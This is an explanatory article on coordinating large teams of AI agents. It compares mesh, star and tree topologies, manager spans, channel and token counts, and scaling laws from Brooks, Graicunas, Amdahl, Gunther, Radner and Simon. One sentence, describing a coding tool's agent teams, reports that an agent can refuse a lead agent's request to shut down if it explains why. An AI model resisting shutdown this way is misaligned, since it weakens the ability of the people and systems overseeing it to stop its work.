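# Coordinating large teams of AI agents: sub-teams, manager agents and the failures they add

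## Teams of AI agents and how they are organised

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a task. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) dates research on such groups to the 1980s, when people programmed each agent by hand, and finds that the organisational patterns of that time still fit agents built on language models. Any such group has to coordinate, which means managing the dependencies between activities, according to a 1994 definition by Malone and Crowston that Moore (2025) adopts in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*. Larger groups may have many more dependencies to manage. The usual remedy, taken from human organisations, is to split a large group into smaller teams and put managers over them.

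### Agents, tokens and context windows

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account of a product by the company behind the Claude models, has the short definition: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. On each turn the model reads its task and everything that has happened so far, then picks an action, such as searching the web or running some code. The tool returns a result, the software adds the action and the result to the history, and the next turn begins. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn roughly like this:

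a(t) = π(h(t)),  o(t) = E(a(t)),  h(t+1) = h(t) with a(t) and o(t) added at the end

Here h is the history, π is the model's way of choosing an action a, and E is the environment, which returns an observation o.

An agent's history grows with every turn, but a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, each of which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. In Anthropic's research system, the window held 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 English words. The system cut text off when an agent's history exceeded that limit, so the agent in charge saved its plan to a separate memory early on. Users also pay by the token, so tokens are the natural unit for comparing the cost of a team with the cost of one agent.

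### Why one agent may not be enough

A single agent works through a task one step at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a request to name all the board members of the companies in the information technology sector of the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly and failed to find the answer. A team succeeded because one agent divided the work among several others, which searched at the same time. Running the searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

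The same request also strains a single agent's context window, because the pages on all those companies add up quickly. In a team, each agent reads in its own context window and returns a short summary. The drawback, which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax", is that agents have to compress what they know into messages, and this always loses some information that a single agent would have kept in its history.

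Roitman recommends having a separate critic agent review each piece of work, because language models tend to be biased when they evaluate their own output. Critics also make mistakes, and can block good work or let bad work through. Kim and colleagues don't count an agent that rereads its own draft as a team, because all of the reasoning still happens in a single loop.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. A good part of that lead may come from using more tokens rather than from teamwork. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained, by itself, 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Its agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. A fair test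 therefore has to give the single agent the same token budget as the team, as Kim and colleagues did.

### Five agents write a report

Suppose five agents, A to E, have to write a report on a city's bus service, with chapters on routes, fares, accidents and finances.

They could work as a flat team, in which no agent has authority over another. If every agent can also message every other agent, the team is a mesh. A channel is a pair of agents that can communicate, whether or not they ever do, so a mesh of five agents has ten channels. When the agent on fares needs a passenger count from the agent on routes, it asks and gets an answer, which takes two messages. But if two chapters use passenger counts from different years, no agent is responsible for noticing or for deciding which year is right.

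If A is put in charge, it becomes the manager agent (also called an orchestrator, lead or supervisor). It divides the report into chapters, assigns them to B, C, D and E, and combines what comes back. Roitman's list of manager duties also includes giving each worker the background its chapter needs, and noticing when a worker has failed and either trying again or passing the job to another. The workers are also known as sub-agents or helpers. If they communicate only with A, the team is a star with four channels. The passenger count now takes four messages, because the question and the answer both go through A. But A sees all the chapters, so it is well placed to catch the mismatched years.

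In a tree, some managers report to other managers. Five agents don't need this much structure, but they could be arranged so that A directs B and E, and B directs C and D. B, C and D then form a sub-team, a group whose members deal mainly with one another and reach everyone else through their manager. They might collect the figures while E drafts the text. The tree has four channels, as many as the star, but only two of them end at A. The number of agents that report directly to a manager is that manager's span of control, and A's has dropped from four to two. *Emergence of Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, lists as one of the tree's merits that designers can add agents at the lower levels without overwhelming the orchestrator. The drawback is that A learns what C finds only in the form B passes on.

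Mesh, star and tree are topologies, or patterns of which agents can communicate with each other. Real systems mix them. For instance, Kim and colleagues tested a hybrid that is a star with a few direct links between workers.

### What "hierarchy" can mean

In the star, A did several jobs. It divided the task, and every message passed through it. It could also check the finished chapters for errors (reviewing), and it could refuse a chapter and send it back (authority). People call a team hierarchical when one agent does any of these jobs, but an agent can do one without doing the others. Moore treats control, information flow and task delegation as separate dimensions of a design, and notes that a system can have a hierarchy of authority while its messages travel freely. Kim and colleagues also distinguish whether an orchestrator can override its workers from who is connected to whom.

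Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead agent, the other agents and ordinary code share the coordination. According to the tool's documentation, the lead creates the tasks, can assign them, and combines the findings at the end, as in a star. Unlike in a star, the other agents can also pick the next free task from a shared list and message one another directly. Under one setting, an agent has to submit a plan to the lead before it may change anything, but the software approves the plan on arrival "without the lead reviewing it". The human user still gets the usual permission prompts for edits and commands. An agent can also refuse the lead's request to shut down, as long as it explains why. The firmest power to reject work lies with a script that the user can attach, which runs whenever an agent is about to mark a task as complete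 and can block it from doing so.

The tool's simpler option, subagents, is much closer to a plain star, because each subagent reports back to the agent that started it.

A team can also be drawn as a star when the agent in the middle has no authority over the others. In the arrangement that Kim and colleagues call independent, several agents work without any contact and send their results to an aggregator, which joins them together without reviewing or comparing them.

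Designers can also split the jobs between agents on purpose. Roitman describes a common pattern in which an orchestrator assigns the work and a critic examines each result before the orchestrator accepts it. An older example is the Contract Net Protocol, which Smith published in 1980. A manager announces a task, other agents decide whether to bid for it, and the manager picks the best bid.

These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. If a team with a manager beats a team without one, the manager may have helped by sparing the workers a lot of messages or by catching their mistakes. The reason matters for design, because if the manager helped by catching mistakes, a flat team with a good critic might do just as well. Comparisons between whole topologies can't always separate the two effects. For example, when Kim and colleagues put an orchestrator over their agents, they added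 central routing and central checking at once.

### The argument over managers

Teams now range from a few agents to thousands. Anthropic's 2025 research system started three to five workers at a time. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead with 999 helpers writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents solved that problem. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project that ran thousands of agents in parallel on data from brain cells.

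At five agents, the choice between a mesh and a star is mostly a matter of taste. At a thousand it isn't, and the reasoning about it starts from three premises:

1. The possible interactions in a team grow much faster than the team does.
2. Sub-teams and managers reduce the interactions.
3. Managers add failures of their own, which a flat team does not have.

A team should have managers if the interactions they save are worth more than the failures they add. Even if all three premises are true, they don't settle this, because each leaves room for argument about how large the savings or the failures are.

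The first premise is about possible channels, and a channel that nobody uses adds almost no overhead. The growth only hurts to the extent that agents message one another or have to keep track of one another's work. Some certainly do, and one fault of Anthropic's early research agents was that they distracted each other with too many updates.

The second premise is true almost by definition for channels, but less clearly so for messages. A manager reduces clutter when the workers have little to say to one another, but if they constantly need one another's results, every exchange has to go through the manager, as the passenger count did. An alternative is for agents to coordinate through a shared record, such as a task list or a code repository that all of them read and write, which also saves messages, with or without a manager.

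On the third premise, Roitman points out that the entire system fails if the manager of a star gets confused or makes something up, and that the manager's context window has to hold the state of the whole project. A manager can also cause delays. The lead in Anthropic's system waited for each batch of workers to finish, so one slow search could block the whole system. But a single agent working alone is also a single point of failure (a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it), as Roitman notes. A manager is therefore a new weakness compared with a flat team, but much less of one compared with the lone agent that the team replaced.

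Whether a team with a manager outperforms a single agent depends on the task. In tests by Kim and colleagues with matched budgets, teams with a manager scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where several agents could work on different parts of a question. They scored 50.3% lower than single agents on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

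## How interactions multiply as a team grows

The first premise, that possible interactions grow much faster than the team, comes from a short piece of arithmetic. In a mesh of n agents, each agent can message n − 1 others. Adding that up over the whole team gives n(n − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each end. The number of channels is therefore

n(n − 1)/2

In a mesh, five agents have 10 channels, 10 agents have 45, and 100 agents have 4,950. A mesh of 1,000 agents, as many as wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, would have 499,500. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples its channels. The nth agent to join adds n − 1 channels, one for each agent already there. A sixth agent on the bus report would add five channels, and a thousandth agent would add 999.

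Nobody disputes this sum. The trouble starts when people use it to estimate how much a team will communicate or what it will cost.

### Channels, messages, dependencies and tokens

In the bus report, the passenger count is a dependency between the chapters on fares and routes. If the chapters need nothing else from one another, two messages are enough to resolve it, and nine of the mesh's ten channels go unused. The number of tokens used depends on how long those messages are and how often agents read them. An agent may read the same message many times because it rereads its history on every turn.

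The task determines how many dependencies there are between agents. If 1,000 agents each write a report on a different city, no agent needs another's report, so they don't have to communicate with each other. A user or a script still has to hand out the cities and collect the reports, which takes 2,000 messages, or two per agent. The 499,500 possible channels between agents go unused and add no work. If the agents work in a chain, where each needs the result of the one before, there are 999 dependencies. The number reaches 499,500 only if every piece of work has to fit every other piece.

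The number of tokens a team reads can also grow faster than the number of messages it sends. If each of n agents posts one message that all the others read, the team sends n messages but reads them n(n − 1) times in total. That is 90 readings for 10 agents and 999,000 for 1,000. If each post is 200 tokens long, every agent in the team of 1,000 has to read 199,800 tokens, which would fill a context window the size of the one in Anthropic's research system before the agent had done any work.

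### The cost of reading everything

In a debate between agents, several agents answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) derives how token use grows when agents keep the full history. If K agents each write answers of L tokens, the history grows by KL tokens each round, and every agent has to read all of it. Over R rounds, total token use grows in proportion to K²R²L. Three agents that debated a school maths problem for five rounds used 59,500 tokens.

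Measurements confirm that reading accounts for most of the cost. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debating agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that corrected their own answers in isolation, although both wrote about the same amount. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a debate involved reading about 15,000 tokens per problem and writing about 2,300. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for 23 small models. Debaters read roughly ten times as many tokens as a control group that voted on independent answers, and were no more accurate.

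The reading also takes up room in the context window. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats the window as a budget that reading and reasoning have to share. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, fixed overhead takes c, and each message from another agent takes m, then an agent has this much room left to think:

W − q − c − (n − 1)m

Each agent that joins gives every other agent m more tokens to read and leaves it m fewer for thinking, so beyond some size a larger group can be less accurate. Whether an agent runs out of tokens depends on its own reading, which grows in proportion to the team's size, even though the team's total reading grows with the square of its size.

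### Brooks and Graicunas

Human teams have the same problem. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, argues that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without having to communicate, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Adding workers to a software project creates extra work. Someone has to train them, which takes effort in proportion to their number. They also have to coordinate, and if each part of the job needs separate coordination with each other part, that effort grows as n(n − 1)/2 for n parts and can cancel out everything the team gained by dividing the work.

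Brooks gives the example of a job of 12 man-months, which three people plan to finish in four months. They take two months to reach a milestone they expected to reach in one. That leaves nine man-months of work and two months to do it in, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people working on the job. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do seven man-months of work. They actually have more to do than that, because dividing the job five ways instead of three wastes some of the finished work. Brooks sums this up in Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which he introduces as an outrageous oversimplification.

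The delay in this example comes from training people and dividing the work again, and doesn't depend on the pairwise formula. A new AI agent needs much less training and can start within seconds, but it has no history and must read the background to its task. The idea that carries over best to agents is Brooks's condition for the formula, that each part of the job needs coordinating with every other part.

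Graicunas, a management consultant, had made a more alarming count in 1933, of the relationships a manager has to keep in mind. Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted the paper in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. If Tom manages Dick and Harry, he can deal with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He can also deal with Dick while Harry is present, or with Harry while Dick is present, which makes two more because people behave differently in company. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick bring the total to six.

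With n subordinates there are n relationships of the first kind and n(n − 1) between the subordinates. For the group relationships, each subordinate can appear with any combination of the others, which gives n(2^(n−1) − 1). The sum is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

This comes to 100 for five subordinates and 5,210 for ten. Counting each pair and each group only once gives 41 and 1,068. Both counts grow exponentially, much faster than the number of channels. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates and probably only four.

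One objection to this count is that managers never use most of the relationships in it. Of the 5,210, 5,110 are group relationships, and no manager of ten people meets separately with every possible combination of them. Graicunas conceded much of this, writing that the count matters much less when subordinates' work doesn't overlap. He gave the example of a British general with six subordinates, three of whom led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) also exempts the lowest level of supervision, where workers repeat one operation and managers can check each worker's output figures. The formula fits a manager agent even less well if its workers report to it one at a time.

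### How many channels do agents use?

The same objection applies to channels, and for AI agents researchers can test it by logging the messages. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages in 1,902 runs in which up to 16 Claude agents wrote small Python programs. They used two kinds of task. In the distributed task, each agent held part of a specification, and the team had to piece the whole together. In the chained task, each agent handled some consecutive steps of a process and had to agree with its neighbours on what passed between them.

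At first sight, the results suggest that the number of messages grows quadratically with team size. On the chained task, it grew as team size to the power of 1.92 between two and eight agents. On the distributed task, one batch of flat teams averaged 6.1 messages with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight.

But each pair communicated less as the teams grew. In that batch, the number of messages from one agent to another fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight. Most pairs made contact early, and many then exchanged few further messages. Destefanis and Aste conclude that the near-quadratic growth comes mostly from these first contacts.

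They also counted lasting partners, defined as two agents where at least one messaged the other twice or more. With eight agents, each could have up to seven partners. The average was 5.5 in the distributed task and 3.0 in the chained task. So a mesh is denser when each agent holds part of the information the whole team needs than when agents only need to agree with their neighbours.

The specification had only four parts, so half of the agents in a team of eight had nothing to contribute. Those four agents sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. To avoid this, Destefanis and Aste also used a chain of 16 steps, which gave every agent work even in a team of 16. With the chain, the number of messages rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, but was almost the same, 46.8, with 16.

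Destefanis and Aste take this to mean that messaging overhead stops growing in the largest teams, but that holds only for the number of messages sent. From the team of eight to the team of 16, messages to a single agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0. If every other agent reads each broadcast, the number of times an agent read a message rose from about 120 to about 520 per run.

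### Two models of output

Researchers have borrowed two formulas from parallel computing to estimate how much work a team gets done, which counts of channels and messages don't measure. People in that field have long studied how much faster a job runs on many processors than on one.

The older one is Amdahl's law. Suppose a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence. N workers then need (1 − p) + p/N of the time that one worker needs, so the speed-up is

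1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a job can run in parallel, even an unlimited number of workers can finish it only 20 times as fast as one worker, because the remaining 5% still takes the same time. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, leaves out the time workers spend communicating. It also assumes the size of the job is fixed, whereas Gustafson's law, which gives larger speedups, assumes the job grows with the number of workers.

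According to Amdahl's law, another worker can be useless but never harmful. In 1993 Gunther drew attention to the possibility that coordination could cost more than the added workers produce, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) recounts. Gunther's universal scalability law gives the output of N workers, compared with one, as

N/(1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The a term is contention, the time lost waiting for something only one worker can use at a time. The b term is coherency, the time spent keeping information consistent between workers. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) lists tasks that need locking or a fixed sequence as examples of contention, and computers with conflicting versions of the same data as an example of coherency. In an agent team, waiting to edit a file that another agent has locked would be contention, and telling every agent that the passenger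 count has changed would be coherency.

Without the b term, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a = 1 − p, which Gunther (2008) treats as a special case in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*. N(N − 1) is twice the number of channels, so the b term grows in proportion to the number of possible pairs in the team. In an article for Web Performance Calendar, Gunther compares this effect to Brooks's law, using the example of a late meal that takes even longer with more cooks in the kitchen.

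It is easier to see what happens by working out the time the team needs per unit of work, which is one divided by the output:

(1 − a)/N + a + b(N − 1)

The first part shrinks as more workers share the load, the second stays the same, and the third grows by b with each added worker. Output peaks when adding a worker would increase the third part by as much as it reduces the first, at about N = √((1 − a)/b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.001, that is about 31 workers.

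| Agents | Possible channels | Output by Amdahl's law (a = 0.05) | Output by Gunther's law (a = 0.05, b = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 465 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

For a team of five, it hardly matters which formula is right. Under Gunther's law, 31 agents produce about nine times the output of one agent, 100 produce only 6.3 times as much, and 1,000 produce slightly less than one agent alone.

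These values of a and b are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to b. If b were ten times smaller, output would peak at 97 agents instead of 31. The form of the b term matters even more. If each agent had to stay consistent with only four others at any team size, the term would be 4bN instead of bN(N − 1), and output would keep rising towards about 18.5. The fall in output after the peak therefore depends on the assumption that every agent has to stay consistent with every other agent.

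### Testing the models on language models

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming jobs, of which 18, 10 or 4 were independent, depending on the version. The researchers treated these versions as having a parallel share, p, of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Under the law, five agents could then work at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

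When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the results followed the predicted order, and teams gained almost nothing on the most sequential version. On the most parallel version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit, but it was not clear that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own jobs and messaged one another about who would do what. The median speed-up dropped from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Amdahl's law can't produce a speed-up below 1, so something other than the order of the jobs was slowing the teams. Agents overwrote each other's files and spent whole rounds communicating without finishing anything. Gunther's law allows for such slowdowns, but Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing it to future work. The blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* already uses it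 to explain the problem to programmers.

Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, adapt Amdahl's law to agents by adding an efficiency factor E, so that N agents count as only N × E. If 80% of a code review can run in parallel and E is 0.8, two agents work 1.43 times as fast as one, four 2.22 times, eight 3.08 times and sixteen 3.81 times. They present this as an unvalidated rule of thumb. Under the formula, adding agents always helps a little if E stays the same, so it can describe a team that slows down as it grows only if E falls with team size.

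Some teams of language models perform worse as they grow. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as agents were added in every model family, though the peak came at different team sizes. The teams in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) seem not to have reached that peak. Going from 10 to 20 agents raised total output for most models but lowered efficiency for nearly every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

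Extra agents may repeat what others have already found, which could also produce a curve of this shape, so the curve alone doesn't prove that communication is the cause. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, with two parameters that a small pilot can estimate. One of them determines whether the number of contributing agents keeps growing with the team or reaches a hard limit, even if communication adds no overhead.

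Token counts have a similar ambiguity. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. The total still rose with every increase in team size, and tokens per agent can fall just because more agents are sharing the same job. The rise in tokens per agent in larger teams is more informative, because it means the total was then growing faster than the team. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns also grew faster than the team. But Wu and colleagues could not separate the tokens used for coordination from those used for the work itself, and they describe the quadratic formula as a limit on potential interaction only.

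The formula gives only the maximum number of pairs that can communicate, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a team of n agents. It sets no upper or lower bound on the tokens they use. Half a million channels use no tokens if no agent sends a message, and two agents can exchange messages until their context windows are full. To estimate token use, a designer has to know how many agents need one another's results and how many will read each message.

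## How sub-teams and managers reduce interactions

A mesh of 1,000 workers has 499,500 channels. A designer can remove nearly all of them by letting workers communicate only with a manager. If one manager directs all 1,000 workers, the team is a star with 1,000 channels. If each manager directs only ten agents, the team is a tree with 111 managers on three levels. At the lowest level, 100 managers each direct a sub-team of ten workers. Ten more managers direct those 100, and one manager at the top directs the ten. Every agent except the top manager has one channel to its manager, so the tree has 1,110 channels.

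By this count, the tree is slightly worse than the star because it needs 110 more channels and 110 more managers. Its advantage is that it limits how much any one agent has to read.

### What each arrangement costs

Suppose every worker writes a 500-token report each round. If everyone in the mesh reads every report, each worker reads almost 500,000 tokens and the whole team reads almost 500 million. In the star, only the manager reads the reports, so the team's total falls to 500,000 tokens. But the manager still reads as much as each worker did in the mesh, which is two and a half times the context window in Anthropic's research system. It could read the reports in batches and keep notes, but then some workers would wait a long time for an answer.

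In the tree, each manager reads ten reports and writes one report of 500 tokens for its own manager. No manager reads more than 5,000 tokens a round. The team reads 555,000 tokens in total, a little more than in the star, because the upper managers read summaries of what the lower ones have already read.

| Arrangement | Channels | Busiest agent's reading (tokens) | Whole team's reading (tokens) | Managers between the most distant workers |
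|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 499,500 | 499,500 | 499.5 million | 0 |
| Star | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 |
| Tree | 1,110 | 5,000 | 555,000 | 5 |
| Tree with contact inside sub-teams | 5,610 | 5,000 | 5.1 million | 5 |

These figures depend on the length of the reports. If each report were 50 tokens, the star's manager would read only 50,000 tokens a round, and the case for a tree would be much weaker. Designers have put this many agents under one manager, as in the team that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

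The tree has two drawbacks. First, the top manager gets very little information about each worker. It reads 5,000 tokens in place of the 500,000 that the workers wrote, or five tokens per worker. Second, most workers can reach each other only through the top manager. Each has nine colleagues in its own sub-team, another 90 under the same second-level manager, and 900 elsewhere, so this applies to about 90% of pairs. Communication between such a pair goes up through three managers to the top and down through two more, so it takes six messages instead of one.

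The designer can restore some channels. If the ten workers in each sub-team may talk to one another, each sub-team gains 45 channels and the whole team gains 4,500, bringing the total to 5,610, which is still only about 1% of the mesh's. Members of a sub-team then no longer need their manager to pass on messages, but if they also read one another's reports, the team's total reading rises ninefold. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, mention a similar remedy for longer distances, in which designers add direct links inside the tree so that fewer messages have to travel up and down it.

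### Span and depth

A manager with a span of s directs s agents. If those agents are also managers with a span of s, there are s² agents two levels down, and a tree with d levels of managers has s^d workers. Turning this around gives the number of levels that n workers need:

d = log n / log s

With a span of ten, 1,000 workers need three levels of managers and a million workers need six. Making the team ten times larger adds one level to the tree but multiplies the channels of a mesh by about 100. This slow growth in depth is the main appeal of hierarchies for very large teams. In a full tree with n workers, d levels of managers and a span of s, the longest path between two workers passes through 2d − 1 managers, and there are (n − 1)/(s − 1) managers in all.

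A wider span means fewer levels and fewer managers, but each manager has more to read. To see how the two effects trade off, suppose a manager takes one unit of time to read a report and ten units to write its own, and that all managers on a level work at the same time. The top manager then finishes its report after d(s + 10) units. For 1,000 workers this gives:

| Span | Levels | Managers | Each manager's reading (tokens) | Managers between the most distant workers | Time until the top manager's report |
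|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 999 | 1,000 | 19 | 120 |
| 4 | 5 | 333 | 2,000 | 9 | 70 |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 5,000 | 5 | 60 |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | up to 16,000 | 3 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 | 1 | 1,010 |

A span of ten is the fastest of the five here only because of the assumed writing time. If writing took no time, spans of two and four would be fastest, at 20 units each. If it took 100 units, a span of 32 would be fastest. So the faster an agent reads relative to how fast it writes, the more workers it should manage, as long as their reports fit in its context window.

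So and Durfee (1996), in *Designing Tree-Structured Organizations for Computational Agents*, analysed the same trade-off with a more careful model of how long a tree of software agents takes to respond. The best span depended on the size of the task and how finely it was divided, but it always fell within a fairly narrow range. The model's predictions correlated with the performance of a real system that monitored a computer network. Horling and Lesser, who surveyed nine ways to organise software agents, warn that agents with many connections can become overloaded in a very flat hierarchy, and that information takes too long to pass through the levels of a very tall one. They also find general agreement that no single form of organisation suits every situation.

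The span can vary across the tree. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) gives conditions under which human organisations that need to act quickly should give managers nearer the top fewer subordinates and have them spend more time coordinating those subordinates. Agents can also adjust the tree while they work. Horling and Lesser describe systems in which an overloaded agent creates a copy of itself and hands over some of its tasks, which adds a level to the hierarchy if the copy reports to the original.

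### The fastest possible hierarchy

Economists have worked out the fastest a hierarchy can reach a decision. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, models managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to decide. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, explain the result with P managers who have to pick the best of N projects, where each manager can process one project per unit of time.

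In Radner's fastest arrangement, the managers first divide the projects equally, and each picks the best from its own share. Half of the managers then pass their choice to the other half, who compare it with their own. The number of managers still at work halves again and again until one remains. The whole process takes

N/P + log₂ P

units of time. If one manager instead collects the choices of all the others, it takes N/(P − 1) + P − 1 units. With 1,024 projects and 128 managers, Radner's arrangement takes 15 units and the single collector about 135.

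A regular tree of 127 managers, in which every manager above the lowest level has exactly two subordinates, needs 28 units. It is slower because only the 64 managers at the bottom look at projects, while the other 63 wait for them. In Radner's arrangement, even the top manager starts with a share of the projects and later receives results from seven direct subordinates on different levels. The 111 managers in the tree of 1,000 workers also have nothing to read until the level below has finished. A designer could give them some of the work to do in the meantime.

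Adding managers eventually stops reducing delay. Radner's arrangement takes 11 units of time to deal with 1,024 projects, whether it has 512 managers or 1,024. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) uses the term "iron law of delay" to mean that an organisation's delay keeps growing with the size of the problem, however many processors it has.

These results apply to operations like addition or picking the larger of two numbers, where the order in which items are combined doesn't matter and each result is as short as one of the original items. Summarising research is different, because a detail in one report may look trivial until a manager reads a second report that contradicts it, and by then a lower manager may have left it out. Radner's formula is therefore probably too optimistic for managers that summarise prose.

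### When sub-teams save interactions

All of this assumes that workers rarely need the channels that the tree removes, which is true if the task is nearly decomposable. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has almost the same temperature. Simon concludes that each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the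 short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

The first conclusion explains why sub-teams can work for a while without hearing from one another, and the second explains why a manager's summary can be enough when they do need information from each other. Once the cubicles in a room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer describes the room as well as ten would. A 500-token report on a sub-team works the same way. But if a worker needs an exact figure from a particular worker elsewhere, the summary probably won't contain it, and the worker has to send a request through the tree.

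A chain of 1,000 steps is easy to divide among sub-teams. If each sub-team takes ten consecutive steps, 900 of the 999 dependencies fall inside sub-teams, 90 fall between sub-teams with the same second-level manager, and only nine involve the top manager. If the task instead has 1,000 pieces that must all fit one another, only 4,500 of the 499,500 dependencies fall inside sub-teams, and 450,000 involve the top manager. Dividing the workers differently wouldn't help, because no group of pieces is more closely connected than any other.

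Most tasks lie somewhere between these two, and for them the choice of division matters a great deal. Suppose the bus report covers two cities, Leeds and York, with one worker on routes and one on fares for each city. The fares chapter for a city relies heavily on its routes chapter. Chapters on the same subject in different cities only need to agree on a format. This table gives the number of messages each pair has to exchange:

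| | Leeds routes | Leeds fares | York routes | York fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leeds routes** | – | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Leeds fares** | 10 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **York routes** | 1 | 0 | – | 10 |
| **York fares** | 0 | 1 | 10 | – |

In a mesh, the four workers would send 22 messages. Suppose the workers are instead split into two sub-teams, each with a manager, and a third manager oversees both. Workers in the same sub-team can talk directly, but a message to the other sub-team passes through all three managers, so it has to be sent four times. With one sub-team per city, 20 messages go directly and two go through the managers, for a total of 28. With one sub-team for routes and one for fares, two go directly and 20 go through the managers, for a total of 82. Both divisions have the same number of agents and channels, and both look sensible on an organisation chart. But the second separates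 the workers who exchange the most messages, so the top manager has to forward 20 messages instead of two.

The effect is much worse in a large team. Suppose each of the 1,000 workers has to exchange one message a round with each of nine others. If those nine are the rest of its sub-team, no manager has to forward anything. If they are scattered at random, about 4,050 of the 4,500 messages go through the top manager. At 200 tokens each, the top manager has to read 810,000 tokens a round instead of the intended 5,000.

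Designers therefore need at least a good guess at the dependencies before they divide the work. Simon suggests charting who talks to whom in a society and looking for dense clusters. A designer could do the same with the message logs of a small flat team. In the logs that Destefanis and Aste collected, agents had fewer lasting partners on the chained task than on the distributed one, which suggests that the chained task would be easier to divide. Some software tries to work out the dependencies from the task itself. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for small language models that breaks a complex request into subtasks and maps which ones depend on which. The system can run the subtasks in parallel if none depends on another, and it runs them in order if they form a sequence.

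Simon also has an argument for sub-teams based on the work lost to interruptions. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start the watch again whenever the phone rings. The other builds each watch from 111 sub-assemblies of ten pieces each, arranged like the 111 managers and their subordinates, and loses only the sub-assembly in hand. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Finishing and saving work in small pieces can likewise limit what a large agent team loses when an agent crashes halfway through a job, but a flat team or a single agent can also work this way.

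### Hierarchies that form during the work

A designer who sets the hierarchy in advance has to guess how the task will divide. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), agents build the hierarchy as they work, by bidding for tasks that managers announce. An agent that wins a contract can split the task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of the new contracts. Repeated splitting produces a hierarchy that follows the structure of the task.

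The manager and contractor roles last only as long as the contract. An agent can manage one task while carrying out another, so unlike the upper managers in a regular tree, it doesn't have to sit idle until its contractors report back.

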